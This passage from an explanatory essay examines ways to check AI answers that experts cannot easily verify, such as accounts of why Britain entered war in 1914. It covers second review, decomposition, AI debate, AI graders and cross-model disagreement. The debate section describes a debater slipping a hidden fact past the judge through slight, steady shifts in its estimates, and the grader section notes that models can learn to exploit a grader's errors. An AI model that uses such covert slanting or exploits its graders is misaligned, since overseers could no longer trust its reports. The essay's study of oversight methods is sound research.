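| "It relies on a letter from 1915, after the decision" | Checks the date, and confirms the rejection if she is right |
| "The third paragraph doesn't follow from the second" | Asks someone else to check the inference |
| "No Liberal minister would have thought that" | Asks what shows this, then consults someone who has read those ministers' papers |
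| "The conclusion is absurd" | Asks which premise she doubts, then sends the answer to a second reviewer |
| "Something is wrong, but I can't say what" | Sends the answer to a second reviewer |

An expert who rejects an answer but can't identify the defect may still be right. The neonatal nurses, for example, couldn't at first describe the signs of infection they were seeing. The expert's rejection should therefore stand for now but not be final. Experts can also invent a fault to justify a verdict they have already reached, so someone else should confirm any fault that anyone can check.

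The second reviewer should see the full argument and evidence but not the first verdict. It also helps to choose someone with a different background. *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026) examined a NASA competition in which 354 evaluators judged 101 designs for a robotic arm. Evaluators whose expertise spanned several fields rated the designs' novelty higher than single-field specialists did, but rated their feasibility about the same. Evaluators from neighbouring fields gave higher ratings for both. Wang and Veugelers, in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, similarly found that novel papers attract more citations from other fields but not from their own. For an answer about Asquith's Cabinet, the second reviewer might be a political scientist who studies coalitions, as long as a historian checks the details.

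Finally, the organiser should audit a random sample of all rejections, including those with a confirmed defect, because a small error may have led an expert to reject a good interpretation. If careful reviewers spend a day on each of 30 rejected answers and decide that 5 were sound, the estimated share of rejected answers that were sound is 17%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 34%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to tell whether the screen was rejecting a few good answers or many.

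Rejections by journals are easier to follow up, because authors can submit the paper elsewhere. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, tracked manuscripts at three leading medical journals and found that editors and reviewers generally made good decisions. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that rejected papers received on average 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them.

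However, averages can hide serious mistakes. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* tracked papers that a journal of social simulation had turned down. Those that appeared in other journals averaged about 14 citations, compared with 34 for the journal's own articles. The standard deviation for the rejected papers was 28, twice their average, so a few must have been cited very often. But citations measure popularity more than soundness, and authors may have improved their papers after rejection.

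The organiser has to keep rejected AI answers because nobody will submit them elsewhere. An audit can't catch a mistake that the auditors share with the experts. For example, auditors in 1880 would also have believed in the aether. But if the organiser archives each rejected answer with the reasons for its rejection, someone can at least reconsider it when new evidence undermines one of those reasons.

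### Training a model on the verdicts

Skipping these steps does more harm if a developer uses the verdicts to train a model. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the model will then learn the experts' systematic mistakes.

The historian rejected 6 of the 60 sound answers about 1914. If 10 of the 60 gave an unfamiliar account, and all 6 false rejections were among those 10, she passed 4 of the 10 unfamiliar answers and all 50 familiar ones. The developer then trains the model to write answers like the ones she passed, and repeats this with each new batch. If the model exactly reproduces the mix of answers she passed, each round multiplies the odds of an unfamiliar answer by 0.4.

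| Training rounds | Unfamiliar share of sound answers, without second review | Sound answers she rejects | Unfamiliar share, if second review rescues half of her false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 10% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 7.4% | 4.4% | 12.3% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 0.8% | 6.4% |

Real training is messier than this, but the direction would be the same. A second review slows the loss but doesn't stop it. Physicists abandoned the aether partly because they kept testing rival ideas, and a model trained this way would gradually stop suggesting such ideas.

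The historian's record would also look better with each round. After three rounds she rejects fewer than 1 in 100 of the sound answers she sees. Her judgement hasn't changed, but the model has nearly stopped writing the sound answers she would reject.

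## Adding other checks to the experts' judgement

Suppose an organiser has 1,000 AI answers and only three historians. The historians can't read every answer carefully, and asking them for more verdicts won't reveal the mistakes all three share. The organiser can split the answers into smaller questions, have AI systems argue with each other, or fit an AI grader to the historians' ratings. These methods can save a lot of expert time, but they mostly still rely on the experts' judgement, applied to a smaller question or at an earlier stage.

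### Splitting a question into parts

*Decomposition* means replacing a question that is hard to judge with several that are easier:

1. A person or an AI system lists the claims that the answer depends on.
2. They split each claim again until someone can check the pieces.
3. People check the pieces, or a sample of them.
4. The organiser combines the results into a verdict on the whole answer.

In the 1914 example, a research assistant had already separated the dates and quotations from the interpretation. Decomposition would also split the claim that Belgium was mainly a pretext into parts. Documents can show which ministers were undecided on 2 August and what some of them wrote about Belgium in private. But the claim depends mostly on whether these ministers would have supported war if the German army had gone round Belgium, and no document shows that.

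Bowkis and colleagues make this objection to decomposition in general. Some pieces will still be fuzzy, and existing methods assume that one person can judge each piece correctly. Decomposition still helps if every piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research. It may help only a little in the 1914 case. Asking what a few undecided ministers would have done is narrower than asking why Britain went to war, but a historian's answer will probably follow from what she already thinks about the war.

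Combining the probabilities of separate claims is also difficult, because the claims may be connected. Suppose an account needs five claims to be true, and each has a 90% chance. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 59%. If they all rest on one reading of Asquith's letters, they may be either all true or all false, and the chance is then 90%. It could also be as low as 50%, if no two of the claims can be false at once. Bowkis and colleagues say that no existing method handles such connections satisfactorily.

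Small checks work much better on claims that are simply true or false. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when several small checks by one person are more reliable than one large check. A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI system says. Choosing what to check at random provides that known chance. If an essay has 30 citations and one is invented, someone who looks up 10 at random has a one-in-three chance of finding it. That chance is not guaranteed if the AI system suggests which 10 to look up.

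Extra checks also give a sound answer more chances to fail. Suppose the assistant wrongly fails 2% of genuine citations, perhaps because the page numbers come from another edition. If one failure is enough to reject an essay, an essay with only genuine citations passes 10 checks 82% of the time, but 30 checks only 55%.

Zhang and colleagues leave out statements that have no definite truth value, so their guarantees don't cover the pretext claim. They also cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

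### Debate between AI systems

AI debate uses an opponent to find the piece that matters most. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, and in outline it works like this:

1. One AI system defends an answer, and another argues against it.
2. The opponent attacks a step in the argument, and the defender breaks that step into smaller ones.
3. They repeat this until they disagree about something small enough for a judge to check.
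4. The judge decides that point, and with it the debate.

The judge reads only a small part of what may be a very long argument. But a debate about the pretext account might end with the question of whether Asquith's letter to Venetia Stanley shows real concern for Belgium, and the judge would still have to be a historian to answer it.

Debate has helped people on questions with known answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Their accuracy on related topics also rose, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this increase was far from statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments in which judges did better with two debaters than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When the advisers were human, many of the judges' errors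 occurred because the adviser obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out.

There is less agreement about whether an AI system can replace the human judge. Weaker AI judges didn't correct themselves in the study just mentioned. But *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19 and judges with strong prior beliefs, found the AI judges more accurate than the humans. After a debate, AI judges imitating particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for humans. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of several ways to supervise a more capable AI system. Debate did best, but every method failed more often as the supervised system became stronger.

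On questions without known answers, a debate may mainly show what the debaters believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions and found that AI systems argued more persuasively for the side they already believed. This is reassuring if their beliefs are usually right. An organiser can at least run each debate twice, swapping the sides the second time. If the pretext account wins only when one model defends it, the win is better evidence about the debaters than about the Cabinet.

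### True statements that steer the judge

A debate can also reach the right verdict but leave the judge with a misleading impression. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater can do this honestly while choosing evidence that hints that maintenance was neglected. Nobody asked about maintenance, and the opponent has no reason to dispute the hint.

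Their main result, published in September, is a mathematical proof about a simplified debate. A debater works through a long calculation and, at each step, states the probability of the next result. A cross-examiner makes its own estimate and stops the debate if the two differ too much. The judge then tests the disputed step and decides who was right.

Now suppose the debater conveys a hidden fact by shifting every estimate slightly in the same direction, up or down depending on the fact. If the shift is small enough, the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what the calculation implies. But the shifts add up. The information the record reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until the fact is fully revealed.

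The proof measures how much information the record reveals, not whether a person would notice or believe it. The guarantee about winning also covers only shifts of at most about 0.04 percentage points per step, so conveying one yes-or-no fact would take at least tens of thousands of steps, far more than an ordinary debate has. But a historian can't detect a slant nearly that small in a choice of quotations, so a debater writing prose may have much more freedom than the one in the proof.

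Holland and colleagues' partial remedy is to let the cross-examiner also object to a persistent drift over many recent steps. A debater whose shifts are large enough for this test to detect wins less than 1% of the time, while an honest one with a correct claim still wins at least 60%. The judge has to examine a stretch of the record 100 times as long to catch shifts a tenth of the size. In a historical debate, the organiser could ask the judge afterwards what else she now believes about the Cabinet, and have someone check those beliefs against the sources.

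### AI graders fitted to expert ratings

An AI grader is a language model that scores answers in place of an expert. To build one, an organiser:

1. collects experts' ratings of a few hundred answers, or asks the experts to write detailed criteria;
2. gives these to a model as instructions and examples, or trains the model on them;
3. compares the model's scores with experts' scores on answers that it hasn't seen;
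4. uses it on the remaining answers if the agreement is good enough.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, did this on a large scale for the examinations that selected Chinese imperial officials for over 1,300 years. Historians wrote 400 questions and 10,891 criteria for marking the answers, and revised many of the criteria after seeing what models wrote. To choose a grader, the researchers had human experts and six models mark the same 50 answers, criterion by criterion.

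About 59% of the criteria concern the organisation of facts. Fewer than 1% concern how well an answer brings different viewpoints together, although the more advanced skills carry more weight. The historians also discarded questions too subjective or contested for stable criteria, and those questions most need a plausibility screen. The grader still relies on the historians' judgement, which they exercised when they decided what a good answer must contain.

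#### Measuring a grader against the experts

Researchers usually compare a grader's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, two experts and several models marked answers to 101 tasks. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts agreed with each other at 0.59, and the best models agreed with them at about 0.60. This standard is easier to meet when experts hardly agree with each other. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), agreement averaged only 0.24 between reviewers and 0.38 between panel members.

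A grader can agree with human experts more closely than they agree with each other, although *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) calls agreement between humans the practical ceiling for a grader on subjective criteria. Suppose an expert's mark is the sum of three independent parts with equal variance: the answer's quality, an error that all the experts share, and an error of her own. Two experts' marks then correlate at 0.67. A grader that had learned to predict the average mark of many such experts would leave out the personal errors, and its marks would correlate with each expert's at 0.82.

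This grader's marks would also correlate better with quality than any single expert's (0.71 compared with 0.58). But the grader would reproduce the experts' shared error in full, and comparing its marks with theirs would make that error look like skill. An organiser can therefore use a grader to reduce noise, but not to detect an error that all the historians share.

#### Where graders do badly

Graders tend to agree with people least on the questions where people agree least with each other. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to 14 questions about tendencies in legal thought. Models agreed with people 75% to 79% of the time on the five questions where people agreed with each other most (76% to 81%), and 48% and 54% of the time on the two where people agreed least (51% and 53%).

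In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), AI graders agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with each other on a verifiable criterion, but only 58% and 66% as much on two subjective ones. Clearer instructions may not fix this. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the criteria without using human ratings made AI graders agree more with each other, but not with people. Another method is to drop the criteria on which graders disagree. In *CalibratedRubric* (2026), this raised agreement with human ratings from 0.60 to 0.74 on one test, but the method covered little of the work that involved reasoning from evidence.

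A grader can also exclude a minority view. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong and Lertprasertphakorn, 2026) compared 26 models with three examiners marking essays for the Thai bar exam. Everyone gave similar marks when the marking rules were clear, but the rules didn't cover essays that reached the right result without citing the decisive statute. Two examiners gave such essays 6 to 8 points, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Twenty-two models marked roughly like the majority, and none consistently marked like the third examiner. Choosing the grader that agrees best with a panel also favours the majority. If most of the historians on a panel think Belgium mattered most, a grader chosen this way could reject accounts that the other historians would have defended.

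A grader may also be unreliable if it was fitted to the wrong kind of answer. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, a model passed a statistical test for replacing an expert when it graded solutions by people, but failed when it graded solutions by AI systems. Cooper and colleagues warn of a similar problem in their ratings of philosophical critiques. The long critiques they wrote themselves were nearly always strong, while model-written ones were disproportionately weak, so a grader could score well by recognising the style alone. An organiser should therefore fit and test a grader on answers from the model being screened.

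Graders can be too lenient or too harsh. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found them stricter than experts about whether research plans met particular criteria, whereas the graders in *CalibratedRubric* approved more often than people did. The historians should keep marking a random sample of the graded answers, including ones the grader rejected. The historians need to do this more often if the developer trains a model on the grader's scores, because the model may learn to exploit the grader's errors.

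### Disagreement between models

An organiser can also look for trouble without any expert ratings, by showing one model's answer to another. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, wanted to catch confident errors, where a model is wrong but its own probabilities show no doubt. In the study, published in March, a second model reads the question and the answer, and the researchers calculate how improbable it finds each word or word fragment. They combine the probabilities into a measure called perplexity:

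perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities of the *n* fragments. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the second model found each fragment as probable as one of two equally likely options. If the answer gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, a model that assigns a high probability to "1941" will assign a low one to "1942", which raises the perplexity.

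The researchers tested seven small models, with at most 8 billion parameters each, on multiple-choice questions, trivia and arithmetic problems. They measured how often a wrong answer got a higher warning score than a right one, where guessing would give 50%. On the multiple-choice questions, the second model's perplexity averaged 73%, compared with 59% for a measure of the first model's own uncertainty. On arithmetic, the figures were 62% and 58%. On trivia without a reference text, the first model's own uncertainty did better, with 78% compared with 75%.

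The warning failed when both models had the same gaps in their knowledge. For one pair of models that did almost equally well on trivia, the warning scored 42%, which is worse than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, however, the second model didn't need to be more capable, because models from different families often made different mistakes.

All these questions had known answers, mostly short ones. The measure would probably work poorly on essays, because it averages over the whole text. A four-fragment answer has a perplexity of 2 if every fragment has a probability of 50%, and 5.3 if one of them has a probability of 1% instead. In an essay with 500 other fragments at 50%, the same 1% fragment raises the perplexity only from 2 to 2.02. Gorbett and Jana add that the second model may give a correct answer a high perplexity because its wording is unfamiliar.

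It would make more sense to ask several models the historical question separately and compare their answers. Gorbett and Jana found that comparing two models' answers was much more accurate than perplexity on arithmetic, though it takes more computing. But disagreement about the pretext account wouldn't show that either answer was defective, since both could be plausible. Agreement would be weak evidence too, because the models may have learned the same textbook account. The organiser can use disagreement to decide which answers the historians should read first, but the historians still have to read some of the answers the models agree on.

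### Trusting methods that work elsewhere

A more ambitious idea is to test an AI system's way of reasoning where answers can be checked, and then trust it where they can't. The researcher Carl Shulman proposed a version for future AI systems far more capable than people. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, describes it this way:

1. Developers build several such systems with different rules for forming beliefs. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, for example, and another might prefer simple theories.
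2. They test all the systems on mathematics, physical science, forecasting and other subjects with checkable answers.
3. They put philosophical questions to the systems that did best, and trust the answers.

Bentham's Bulldog objects that good reasoning may differ between the two kinds of subject. Science may mostly require simple theories that fit the data, while ethics may also require starting from the right intuitions. Carlsmith has a related concern that part of the right method in philosophy may be specific to humans.

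The selection step has another problem. Suppose two systems reason identically, except that one gives great weight to the intuition that pushing a man off a footbridge is wrong. This intuition makes no difference to a proof or a weather forecast, so the systems get the same scores, and the developers can't use the test to decide which one to trust about the footbridge.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that if systems that reason excellently in other areas can't do philosophy, it is hard to see how we could be sure that any system can. Such systems might also avoid some common human errors, such as neglecting the scale of a problem because it is hard to picture. This is a reason to prefer them to systems that reason badly about everything, but it doesn't justify trusting them on the footbridge case.

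In the comments on Forethought's website, a reader objects that we could also adjust for the differences between the subjects by thinking carefully about them. The author agrees that it would help to add philosophical cases where we are confident of the answer. The reader replies that, besides checking the systems against known answers, we should ask whether their basic rules of reasoning seem plausible in themselves. The proposal then depends on expert judgement again, this time of a method of reasoning. Bowkis and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about training AI systems on easier tasks. We can't directly measure whether a skill has carried over to a task unless we can judge performance on that task.

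The same post suggests that philosophers could grade AI systems for skill, and the best systems could then grade their successors, and so on. This works only if each grader can recognise better philosophy than it can produce, which another commenter sees no reason to assume. Every later generation could also inherit any error that the philosophers shared at the start.

### The checks compared

| Check | Errors it catches | Errors it shares with the experts | Cost |
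|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks of details | Invented citations, wrong dates, misquoted documents | Few, if the checker consults the sources | Minutes to hours per detail; careless checking rejects sound answers |
| Decomposition | Weak steps inside a persuasive whole | Misjudged motives and causes; overlooked connections between the parts | Many small judgements for each answer |
| AI debate | Faults that an opponent can find and the judge can recognise | Anything that the debaters and the judge all take for granted | Two AI systems and a judge's time; the debate may slant the judge's other beliefs |
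| AI grader fitted to experts | Answers that one tired or eccentric expert would misjudge | All the errors that the experts share, and the majority's bias against minority views | Hundreds of expert ratings or detailed criteria, with new ratings for each new model |
| Disagreement between models | Confident errors that the other model doesn't make | Mistakes in accounts that both models and experts learned from the same books | At least one more model for each answer; experts still have to settle the disagreements |
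| Reasoning tested in checkable fields | Overconfidence and poor use of evidence | Mistaken intuitions that make no difference in checkable fields | Several AI systems more capable than any that exist, and an expert judgement that their methods suit philosophy |
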